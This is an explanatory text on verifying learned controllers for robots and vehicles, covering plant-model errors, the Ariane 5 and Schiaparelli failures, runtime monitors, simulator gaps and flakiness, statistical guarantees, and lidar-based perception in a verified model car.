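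Now suppose the timing is right, but the robot needs 2.5 cm to stop, while in the model it stops instantly. The robot again starts 5.5 cm from the wall and reaches it after 0.22 seconds, just as it gets the command to stop, so it would need another 2.5 cm. Both errors together would carry it 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 cm too far.

An ordinary test could easily miss either error. A robot that starts 75 cm from the wall and always takes 0.22 seconds per round receives the stop command when it is 3.5 cm away. With a stopping distance of 2.5 cm, it comes to rest 1 cm from the wall. If only its last driving round is late, it starts that round at 9 cm and ends it at 1.5 cm, too close to stop before the wall. The robot hits the wall only from certain distances, and the proof was supposed to remove the need to search for them.

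A better model removes both errors. Let b be the braking deceleration. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), so stopping from 25 cm/s within 2.5 cm requires b = 125 cm/s². The new invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), meaning that the robot always has room to brake. While it brakes, both sides shrink at the rate v, so the invariant continues to hold. The new test for driving is d ≥ εV + V²/(2b), which leaves room for one full round and then for braking. With ε = 0.30 s, the threshold rises from 5.5 to 10 cm. Teuber and colleagues' invariant for car following has the same form, with the gap and the relative speed in place of d and v.

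The repaired proof still assumes that no round lasts longer than 0.30 seconds. The longest delay seen in tests does not establish this limit, because a longer one may occur later. A hardware timer that cuts the drive whenever 0.30 seconds pass without a new command gives better support, because a stalled program can no longer keep the robot moving. The trusted base then includes the timer and the brakes instead of the program's speed.

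### How a small error grows

Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, limits how far a model can drift from the real system. It requires a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics, which is a number such that the rates of change at two states a distance δ apart never differ by more than Lδ. When L is large, small differences in the state can grow quickly.

Suppose that the model and the real system start in the same state and receive the same commands, and that the model's rate of change is wrong by at most w. Let δ be the distance between the two states after a time t. It grows for two reasons. The model's rate is wrong, which contributes at most w, and the two states are no longer the same, which contributes at most Lδ. Together these give

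δ′ ≤ Lδ + w, and therefore δ ≤ (w/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

With L = 1 per second, w = 0.1 m/s and t = 2 s, the bound is 0.1 × (e² − 1), or about 0.64 metres. Without the feedback from δ, the error would be at most 0.2 metres. After five seconds the bound is 14.7 metres, and after ten it is about 2.2 kilometres. An initial error, for example from an inaccurate sensor, adds its own size multiplied by e^(Lt) to the bound.

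The bound covers the worst case, and in many systems the error stays far below it. If x′ = −x, for example, nearby states approach each other, so an error of 0.1 m/s in the rate can never move the state by more than 0.1 metres. L is still 1, because it measures how fast the distance between two states could change, regardless of whether that distance grows or shrinks.

The bound requires both systems to receive the same commands, and a learned controller may violate this condition. A decision tree can jump from full speed to zero when the distance changes by a millimetre, so a tiny model error may lead to a different action, and the bound then no longer applies. Proofs with an invariant largely avoid this problem because they need the error bound for only one round, since the policy receives a new measurement at the next decision. With the same L and w, the error after 0.1 seconds is at most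 about 1 cm, which a designer can add to the safety margin if w is known.

### Two flights outside the assumed range

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to a number conversion in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion. The software was converting a 64-bit floating-point number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The conversion failed because the number was too large, and the processor shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed diagnostic data as if it were flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles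 to their limit.

The developers had identified seven conversions that could fail like this. They protected only four, to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that the other three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, for which the software was written, but Ariane 5 follows a different path and builds up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off.

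The board describes an informal argument, not a formal proof, based on an assumption about the plant. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's range of velocities would have been valid but would not have saved Ariane 5. However, it would have required somebody to write the range down, where an engineer could have compared it with the new flight path. After the accident, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

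In October 2016, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars. According to the agency's *ExoMars 2016 – Schiaparelli Anomaly Inquiry* (2017), the lander rotated faster than expected when its parachute opened, exceeding the range of its motion sensor. The sensor signalled saturation, and while the signal lasted, the software calculated the lander's orientation by assuming that it was turning at the sensor's maximum rate. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

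The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance reading by the cosine of the lander's tilt. For a tilt of 165°, the cosine is −0.97, so a reading of 4 km would have given an altitude of −3.9 km. No check rejected a negative altitude. The lander released its parachute, fired its engines for three seconds instead of about thirty, and fell from a height of roughly 3.7 km.

The inquiry lists the modelling of the parachute among the root causes, because it led the engineers to expect much gentler motion. They also expected the saturation signal to last only 15 milliseconds. The report doesn't mention a formal proof either. A proof would have needed a bound on the rotation rate, and if that bound had come from the same parachute model, the proof would have failed along with the simulations. The inquiry also blames the handling of the saturated sensor and the lack of checks,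 so a better parachute model was only one of several things that might have saved the lander.

### Making the model cover the machine

One remedy is to include the expected error in the model as a disturbance. If the corridor robot's wheels may turn up to 10% faster than commanded, the distance may shrink at any rate up to 1.1v. The original proof then works with 1.1V in place of V, and the threshold rises from 5.5 to 6.05 cm, which leaves the robot about half a centimetre less corridor to use.

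Whether the robot can be proved safe depends on where the disturbance acts. On a sloping floor, it might roll towards the wall at 1 cm/s even with its wheels commanded to stop. No threshold makes that safe forever, so a proof attempt correctly fails. Bounds on the disturbance that are too loose can enlarge the reachable set so much that a verifier can no longer show that a safe controller is safe.

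Recorded data can help to choose the bounds. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if, at every time step and in every possible test, its reachable set contains all outputs that the real system can produce. If the model cannot reach an unsafe output, the real system cannot reach it either. To build such a model, engineers proceed as follows:

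1. They write down an ordinary model, from physics or by fitting one to data.
2. They add unknown terms wherever the model may be wrong, for example in the friction, the starting state or the sensor readings.
3. They record runs of the real system.
4. A program chooses ranges for the unknown terms that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while every recorded measurement stays inside them.

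The last step gives conformance with the recordings, but the definition requires conformance in every possible test. Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that a finite number of samples cannot prove the general property. They also require the controller to be verified with the same reachability algorithm or one that computes still larger sets, because tools usually compute sets somewhat larger than the true reachable sets, and a recording may fit only because of this excess.

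Measurements from the brake test bench show how much a physical system can vary. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recorded eight stops from 100 km/h with one disc and one set of pads, in dry, wet and corroded conditions and at different temperatures. When they fitted an ordinary model to each run, one parameter of the pressure response varied from 2.2 to 4.1. A conformant model built from six of the runs also contained the other two.

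Eight runs are still very few. The expected probability that a new run stays within the model is at least 1 − p/(n + 1), where n is the number of runs and p is the number of fitted parameters. With six runs and one parameter for each of the six uncertain terms, the bound is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. It also applies only to new runs of the same kind as the recorded ones, and all eight used the same pressure command. The data therefore give no guarantee for a learned policy that pumps the brakes or applies them gently. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would require many more tests with varying commands.

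In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) calculate what more data would achieve. For a simulated pendulum with five fitted parameters, 500 recorded runs guarantee that a new run stays within the model with at least 95% probability. The chance that unrepresentative recordings make this figure wrong is below one in a million. Raising the 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. For an industrial robot arm, models they built from 200 short stretches of recorded movement covered about 98% of other stretches from the same set of recordings.

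A proof about such a model covers all of the model's behaviours, but as many as one in twenty runs of the machine may leave the model. The proof does not guarantee safety on those runs, though they may still be safe. The one-in-twenty limit holds only if future runs come from the same distribution as the recordings, so it does not hold when operating conditions change. Retraining the policy can also break this condition, because a new policy may take the machine through different states.

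After a change to the hardware or software, engineers can widen the ranges by a margin they consider sufficient and repeat the verification. The brake study recommends this as a temporary measure and states that there is no statistical guarantee until new measurements are taken.

### Monitors derived from the proof

A machine can check during operation whether the model currently fits the physical system, instead of trying to show in advance that it always will. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a method that derives monitors for this check from a verified model and proves the monitors correct.

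ModelPlex checks whether the model has at least one run that leads from the previous measured state to the current one. Before the machine starts, a theorem prover reduces this question to arithmetic without differential equations, so the monitor only has to insert the measured numbers during operation. Monitoring the safety condition itself would raise an alarm for the corridor robot only when d falls below zero, after the collision. Monitoring the invariant would be no better here, because the invariant is also d ≥ 0.

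For the corridor robot, the method leads to three checks:

- The controller monitor tests whether each command lies inside the control envelope before the motors receive it. If a learned policy chooses anything else, the fallback controller stops the robot.
- The model monitor, which checks the plant, compares the new distance with the old one. After driving at speed v for a time t, the robot must be at d − vt, and t must not exceed ε.
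- The prediction monitor tests whether the next state would still be safe if the plant deviated from the model by a stated amount. With an allowance of 10% on the speed, it would refuse to let the robot drive from 5.5 cm, because the robot might cover 6.05 cm.

The controller monitor is especially useful for learned policies because it doesn't depend on how the policy works. Bohrer and colleagues use such monitors in VeriPhy. The model monitor is harder to use. A real robot is never exactly at d − vt, so the check needs some tolerance, and sensor error increases the tolerance needed. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more real deviations pass. Mitsch and Platzer suggest treating frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision.

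A model monitor can also react too late. In the example of the late decision, the robot is 5.5 cm from the wall and hits it after 0.22 seconds. The monitor doesn't run again until 0.30 seconds, when it correctly reports that the round took too long. If the late round had come earlier, while the robot was still far from the wall, the same alarm would have stopped it in time.

Even a timely alarm does not restore the guarantee, because the proof of the fallback controller uses the same plant model as the rest of the proof. If the robot skids on a wet floor, the monitor detects that the distance is shrinking too fast and commands a stop, but the proof that stopping is safe assumes that the wheels grip. Stopping may still be the best available action. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a safe fallback only if the deviation from the model stays within a known bound, and they state that no guarantee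 is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model. The prediction monitor uses such a bound, which people have to justify like any other disturbance bound.

### A proved model and a driving simulator

Prebet and colleagues did their highway study in response to a published challenge, which supplied a written specification of a self-driving car, a simulator called highway-env, and networks trained in that simulator. They proved that a control envelope prevents collisions between two cars in one lane, for a trip of any length, when the other car can accelerate or brake at any rate within its limits at any moment. The proof leaves the limits as symbols, so it holds for all permitted values.

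The central condition compares stopping distances. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s. The controlled car, which is behind, can rely on braking at 5 m/s², while the car in front may brake at 8 m/s². The controlled car stops in 90 metres and the front car in 56.25, so the gap must be more than 33.75 metres even if the controlled car brakes immediately. To hold its speed when T is one second, it needs another 30 metres, because it may travel for a full second before its controller can act again.

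The simulator did not match this model, although both were supposed to represent the same car. Prebet and colleagues found several differences:

- In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator, it lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up.
- Cars in the simulator almost never braked hard. Their driving rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, was developed to study traffic jams.
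- The simulated car could always brake with full force, whereas the specification allows weaker braking.
- The simulator seemed to start its runs from only a small part of the permitted situations.

The first difference meant that the proof did not apply to the supplied networks at all. Prebet and colleagues therefore changed the simulator's settings and trained a new network that directly brakes, accelerates or does neither. They reported that it had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs. They then used a verifier to check whether its actions always stay inside the envelope. They later trained a second, smaller network in traffic where the cars in front often braked hard.

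| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 simulated runs | 0 (ordinary traffic) | 0 (front car braking hard) |
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes when started from those regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes when started from those regions, front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The two columns show that a thousand runs without a crash were poor evidence that either network was safe. When the front car braked hard and the controlled car had only its weaker brakes, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The columns do not show which network is safer, because the first was checked with two cars and the second with up to five.

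With a controller monitor, the same network had no crashes in another 1,000 runs under those conditions, and none in ordinary traffic. A variant called a shield, which picks the network's highest-ranked safe action instead of always falling back on braking, did equally well. In ordinary traffic it also matched the unmonitored network's score for driving performance, while the monitor lowered that score by about 5%. The envelope was therefore safe and practical in these tests. Neither network had a proof by itself, and the verifier had shown that both could leave the envelope.

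Some crashes in the study seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 of the second network's counterexamples in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the controlled car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which had been proved safe in those situations. These crashes occurred because the simulator treats each car's speed as constant during each small time step, a method known as Euler approximation. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s stops after exactly 90 metres, but the approximation gives 91.5 metres with ten steps per second and 90.15 with a hundred. When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, the crashes after emergency braking disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network's own actions remained.

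The shield normally monitors whether the plant behaves as modelled and relies on the proof only while it does. In early experiments, the simulator deviated from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced the check to whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to loosen its speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The zero-crash results are good experimental evidence for the shield, but the theorem does not strictly cover those runs, because the check that the simulator matched the model was mostly disabled.

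Prebet and colleagues treated the model as right and the simulator as wrong because the model followed the written specification. They acknowledge that a specification may not always exist, and that in other projects the model may be at fault. The study did not compare either the model or the simulator with a real car, so its results do not show how closely the assumed braking forces and reaction times match those on a road.

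## The simulator

A simulator is a program that calculates, step by step, what a machine and its surroundings do, often including camera images, tyre contact and other drivers. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, runs on a game engine. A plant model is usually a few equations, but a simulator is usually too complicated to prove much about, so engineers run it instead to train policies, search for failures and estimate how often a policy fails.

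A proof about the closed loop does not depend on the simulator in which the policy was trained. If the corridor robot's policy were trained in a simulator with the wrong top speed, a proof that the policy always stops below 5.5 cm would still be valid. The bad simulator would cause harm during training, by producing a policy that fails the check or one that passes it but drives poorly.

The simulator becomes part of the trusted base when people use its runs as evidence. They may measure a value in simulation, such as the longest gap between decisions, and use it in a proof. They may search for failures and treat finding none as evidence of safety. If the policy is too large for a verifier, they may replace the proof with a statistical guarantee from simulated runs.

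### A failure rate from clean runs

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats the simulator as a random number generator. Each run starts from a random state, undergoes random disturbances and ends in success or failure. The method requires no knowledge of how the policy or the simulator works internally, but it assumes that the runs are independent of each other and that the simulator exactly matches the random behaviour of the real system.

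Let q be the probability that a simulated run fails. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − q)^N. This falls to 5% when

(1 − q)^N = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/N, fewer than 5% of such test series would be free of failures. After N clean runs, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate in simulation is at most 3/N. For 10,000 clean runs the bound is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 runs. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise it to about 0.00047.

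The bound applies to the failure rate averaged over the starting states and disturbances the engineers chose to simulate. The first highway network's failure-free runs in ordinary traffic would put its failure rate below 0.3%. That can be correct for ordinary traffic even though the network nearly always crashed when the car in front braked hard.

Running many long simulations also takes a lot of computer time. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each in CARLA, so 10,000 of them would occupy one computer for 90 days.

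Developers often train many policies, test them all and keep the one with the best result, which weakens the guarantee. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and choosing the lowest tends to select one that is. In the worst case, the confidence in the chosen bound is only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. To restore it to 95%, each bound needs a confidence of 99.95%, which raises the bound from 3/N to about 7.6/N. Developers can avoid this correction by choosing a policy first and then testing it on new runs. But if they retrain after every failed test until a policy passes, they again give bad policies many chances to pass by luck.

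### From simulated runs to real ones

The total variation distance measures how much simulated and real runs differ. For any event that can happen during a run, one can compare its probability in simulation with its probability in reality. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Since a failure is one of these events,

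real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + total variation distance.

With a distance of 0.01, the 10,000 clean runs show only that the real failure rate is at most 0.0103, 34 times the simulated bound. A million clean runs would lower the bound on the real rate only to 0.010003. The machine may fail much less often than that, but more simulation cannot show it.

Even a distance of 0.01 would be impressive. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) explains the distance through an ideal observer who sees one run, equally likely to be simulated or real, and guesses which it is. The observer's best possible success rate is one half plus half the distance, so 50.5% for a distance of 0.01.

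Small errors in each step add up over a run. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) tracks them through the overlap between the simulated and real distributions, which is one minus their total variation distance. If the distance per step is at most 0.0001, each step can multiply the overlap by as little as 0.9999. A ten-second run at 50 steps per second has 500 steps, so the overlap can fall to 0.951 and the distance can reach 0.049.

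The total variation distance can also be far too pessimistic. If every simulated position is wrong by a thousandth of a millimetre, the distance may be 1 even though the real machine crashes as often as the simulated one. Vincent and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. When the outcome is either success or failure, it requires only that the real failure rate exceed the simulated one by at most α. The bound on the real failure rate is then 0.0003 + α. They acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. Its value depends on how often the real machine fails, so it has to come from outside the simulator.

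### How training exploits a simulator's errors

A policy's score in simulation is its real performance plus the simulator's error, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring policy favours good policies but also policies with inflated scores. Training repeats this selection many times and moves the policy towards states where the errors raise its score. A simulator may therefore be accurate for a hand-written controller and badly wrong for a policy trained in it. Further tests in the same simulator contain the same errors, so a policy that relies on a bug can pass all of them.

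*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from researchers who use artificial evolution, a method that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the most successful. In one example, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator at first used the Euler approximation, the same simplification that caused false crashes in the highway study. It was accurate enough for typical motion but not for fast motion, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

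When a simulated part swings on a spring, the extra energy comes from the Euler steps. Each step multiplies the part's energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is the angular frequency and h is the length of the time step. With ωh = 0.01, the energy grows by 1% in 100 steps, which is easy to miss. At ten times the frequency, it grows to 2.7 times the original amount in the same number of steps.

Another simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with very few cells, whose lowest parts could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those parts back out, and the creatures used the push to vibrate across the ground.

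These creatures existed only in simulation, and nobody had proved anything about them. They show that optimisation can produce a strategy that relies on a minor numerical error, but not how often this happens when engineers train policies for real machines. A monitor derived from a separate plant model offers some protection because it does not contain the simulator's bug.

### Simulators that contradict themselves and each other

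Engineers often assume that a simulator gives the same result every time it runs the same test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this by running each test ten times. They used the simulators CARLA and BeamNG with several driving systems. In most setups, a test checked whether the car stayed in its lane, kept its distance from other vehicles and fixed objects, and reached its destination. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others, for whichever requirement was least consistent.

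| Driving system and simulator | Tests | Inconsistent tests |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG's built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Pylot, made of separate modules, in CARLA | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA's built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| Transfuser, a single neural network, in CARLA | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, with other traffic | 1,000 | 74% |

In one test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 inconsistent tests and found only one with physically impossible events, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. Most of the others looked like normal driving, so discarding strange runs would not solve the problem. The driving system also contributes to the inconsistency, since the three systems in CARLA differ widely. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026)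 lists possible sources in both the simulator and the driving system, including the physics engine, floating-point arithmetic, message delays and the time a neural network takes to compute.

Later work on CARLA supports the same conclusion. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that about one-third of driving scenarios were potentially inconsistent, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

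A search for failures is less reliable when the same test can give different results each time it is run. With Pylot, running each test once revealed 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while running each one ten times revealed 66.

Nondeterminism affects a statistical guarantee less directly. The derivation of 3/N allows the same starting state to lead to different outcomes, as it does in the real world, but the randomness has to resemble the real world's and be independent from run to run. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated runs in CARLA could put a vehicle or pedestrian up to 59 cm from its average path. The variation stayed within the permitted limit only if the computer ran at no more than 75% of capacity and the run ended at the first collision. A simulated crash rate may therefore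 depend on how busy the computer is, and runs that share an overloaded computer are not independent.

Two simulators can also give different results for the same scenario. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, using the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. They used a search algorithm to look for dangerous scenarios in each simulator, then repeated each scenario in the other.

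The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 PreScan scenarios that had a collision or near miss. Only 78 of them, or 34%, had the same result in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 of the rest, the system did detect the pedestrian, and in the other 106 the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other direction, 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 failures, or 90%, also occurred in PreScan. The search looked for extreme cases, so these percentages do not measure how often the simulators' results differ in ordinary traffic. The study also did not establish which simulator was closer to a real road.

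Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. In their results, the system failed in both simulators whenever the car drove at 72 km/h or more, which is better evidence of a real weakness than a failure in only one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searches for failures on which several simulators agree. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone. Those failures occurred in a digital twin, a simulation of one particular vehicle, so the result does not show how well the two simulators predict failures on a road. Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence of safety than of danger, because they can all leave out the same hazard.

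### Measuring the gap with real trials

Measuring the gap requires data from the real machine. One approach adds the measured gap to the model as a disturbance, much as reachset-conformant models do. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) builds such an enlarged model, proves that it contains the real system's behaviour with high probability, and verifies the controller against it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a separate bound for every state and action, so a large error in one region does not force a wide margin everywhere. The bound holds with a stated probability, but it covers only the average next state, so a single step may deviate further.

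*SPiDR* (2025) instead estimates the gap between simulation and reality from how much a set of randomly varied simulators differ from each other. Its theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the simulated and real outcomes are, so a tiny position error counts as tiny. The theorem has to assume some connection between these simulators and the real machine, because simulators that share a mistake could agree perfectly and all be wrong.

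Another approach skips the dynamics and estimates the policy's average performance directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, perform a small number of trials both on a robot arm and in simulation, with the same object in the same position. Their estimate of real performance is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

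The second term corrects the simulator's bias, and the extra simulated trials reduce the uncertainty in the first term. For a policy that places objects on a plate, 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations gave a 90% confidence interval 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the 60 real trials alone. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. In another experiment, the simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated, and simulation brought no benefit. The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects statistically resemble the real ones. This was only approximately true, because the simulated objects came from a public collection of 3D models.

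*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that does not need paired trials. It tests each possible value μ of the true average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets against μ before every real trial. If μ is correct, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any μ against which the gambler reaches 20 units. Simulators only help to choose the bets, so a bad simulator makes the gambler win more slowly and leaves a wider interval of possible averages, but it cannot make the guarantee false. Across synthetic data and results from physical robots, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those of competing methods.

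Even perfect simulators would not help much with rare crashes. For a possible failure rate μ, the largest bet the method allows multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1/(1 − μ) in each real trial without a failure. After n such trials, the money reaches 20 units when (1 − μ)^n = 0.05, which is the equation that led to 3/N. A bound of 0.0003 would therefore still take about 10,000 real trials without a failure.

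In experiments, policies verified in simulation have worked on real machines, but not reliably. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a four-rotor drone. Training began with a small region of starting states and gradually enlarged it. At each stage, the policy had to pass a statistical test showing with 99% confidence that at most 1% of simulated runs violated the safety limits or fell short of a performance threshold.

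The final policies worked on the real cart and the real drone, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. Some first-stage policies, which had passed the same test on the smaller region, did not transfer. One failed to balance the real pole, and neither of the two drone policies completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator. The first-stage guarantees covered only the first simulator and the smaller region, so the cause may have been different physics, states outside the region, or both. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. But a first-stage policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions did balance the real pole, so region size cannot be the whole explanation.

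The study also included a controller that was proved stable for a simplified linear model without disturbances. The controller failed on the real drone when the fan was on because the plant model was wrong. Policies with only statistical evidence from a richer simulator did better. However, a few successful flights cannot confirm a failure rate of 1% or less, which would take about 300 flights without a failure at 95% confidence.

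### A lunar landing over the wrong terrain

A lunar lander cannot make hundreds of practice landings on the Moon, so its developers depend heavily on simulation. On 26 April 2023, the first lander from the Tokyo company ispace came almost to a stop about 5 km above the surface. Its software had calculated an altitude of zero. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and then, according to the company's analysis, probably fell the rest of the way (ispace, 2023). Images from a NASA orbiter show debris near the planned landing site.

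The company traced the error to the rim of a crater. As the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high, the altitude measured by its sensor rose sharply. The measurement was correct, but it differed from the software's estimate by more than the developers had expected. A filter designed to protect the lander from a faulty sensor classified the reading as abnormal, and the software stopped using the sensor's altitude data.

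ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. It carried out numerous landing simulations before the flight, but found afterwards that they had not adequately included the terrain on the route to the site. The company's account mentions neither a formal proof nor a learned controller. The assumption that failed was that the simulated landings represented the real one. The simulator may have calculated the lander's motion perfectly, and thousands more successful runs over the wrong terrain would not have revealed the problem. A few runs over the actual route might have, and ispace said it would widen the range of its simulations for later missions.

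## Perception

The ispace lander's software rejected a correct altitude reading. A policy can also act on a wrong reading, but most proofs about the closed loop assume this does not happen. In the corridor robot's proof, d is the true distance to the wall, but the policy receives only a laser's measurement of it. Other policies receive a camera image, from which a neural network has to estimate the distance.

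A proof typically describes a policy g that picks the action g(x) in the true state x, but the running machine picks g(h(x, e)), where h is the sensors together with the software that interprets them, and e is everything else that influences a reading, such as fog, low sun or a polished floor. For a camera, nobody can write h down exactly or list everything that belongs in e. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, add that a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, even though the requirement that a car stay in its lane is obvious. Researchers therefore usually ask how wrong perception can be before the machine becomes unsafe, and seldom try to prove that perception is right.

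### Three centimetres in the corridor

The corridor robot's laser can be off by up to 3 cm in either direction. A robot that starts 74 cm from the wall and drives thirteen full rounds is then 2.5 cm away. If the laser reads 5.5 cm at that moment, the test d ≥ εV passes, because εV, the distance the robot covers in a full round, is also 5.5 cm. The robot drives on at 25 cm/s and reaches the wall after a tenth of a second. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that d is the true distance to the wall, and the running program uses the laser's reading instead.

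Adding the largest possible measurement error, E, to the threshold fixes this. The test on the reading r becomes r ≥ εV + E. Whenever it passes, the true distance is at least r − E, which is at least εV, so the original proof applies. The threshold rises from 5.5 to 8.5 cm. Readings that are too short are still safe, but they can make the robot stop when it is almost 11.5 cm from the wall.

A delayed reading has the same effect as one that overstates the distance. If the laser's data take 0.1 seconds to reach the policy, the robot may move 2.5 cm closer during the delay, so the threshold has to rise to 11 cm. A monitor that checks the plant would not detect a constant error of 3 cm, because it compares successive readings and a constant error doesn't change their difference.

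Margins work only when the error is small. If a polished metal wall deflects the laser beam, the sensor may report that the corridor is clear for several metres, an error too large for any useful margin to cover.

### A verified car and reflective walls

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tested how well proofs carry over to a real car when the sensor model leaves out such reflections. Their car is a tenth of normal size and drives along corridors with right-angled turns. Its only sensor is a lidar, which sends out laser beams (rays) in many directions and measures the distance to the first obstacle in each. A neural network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second, while the throttle stays constant.

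The proof needed a model of the car and a model of the lidar. With the measured constants filled in, the car's equations are:

- x′ = v cos θ and y′ = v sin θ
- v′ = 1.633(2.4 − v)
- θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45

Here x and y give the position, v is the speed, θ is the heading and δ is the steering angle. The speed settles at 2.4 m/s. The network can steer up to 15 degrees either way, so the car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.45/tan 15°, or about 1.7 metres.

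The lidar model calculates each reading from the geometry of the walls. If a wall is w metres away, a ray at an angle φ from the shortest line to that wall travels w/cos φ metres before it hits. At 0.75 metres from the wall, the reading is 4.32 metres at 80° and 4.79 metres at 81°, so one degree of uncertainty about the car's heading can make a reading uncertain by almost half a metre. Near a turn, it may also be uncertain which wall a ray hits, and the verifier has to analyse each possibility separately. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays, so Ivanov and colleagues gave most of their networks only 21 rays instead of the 1,081 in a full scan.

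Twelve such networks were trained in simulation with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Training rewarded every step without a crash and penalised sharp steering. The property to prove was that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the corridor stays at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take the first turn and get roughly to the middle of the next corridor.

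Their verifier, Verisig, rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a description that combines differential equations with sudden jumps, so that an existing tool, Flow*, can compute reachable sets for the car and the network together. To limit the accumulated error, Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide, and into narrower ones where the proof failed. They verified ten of the twelve networks. With 41 rays, they completed the proof for 98 of the 100 pieces of one network's strip, and with 61 rays they verified nothing.

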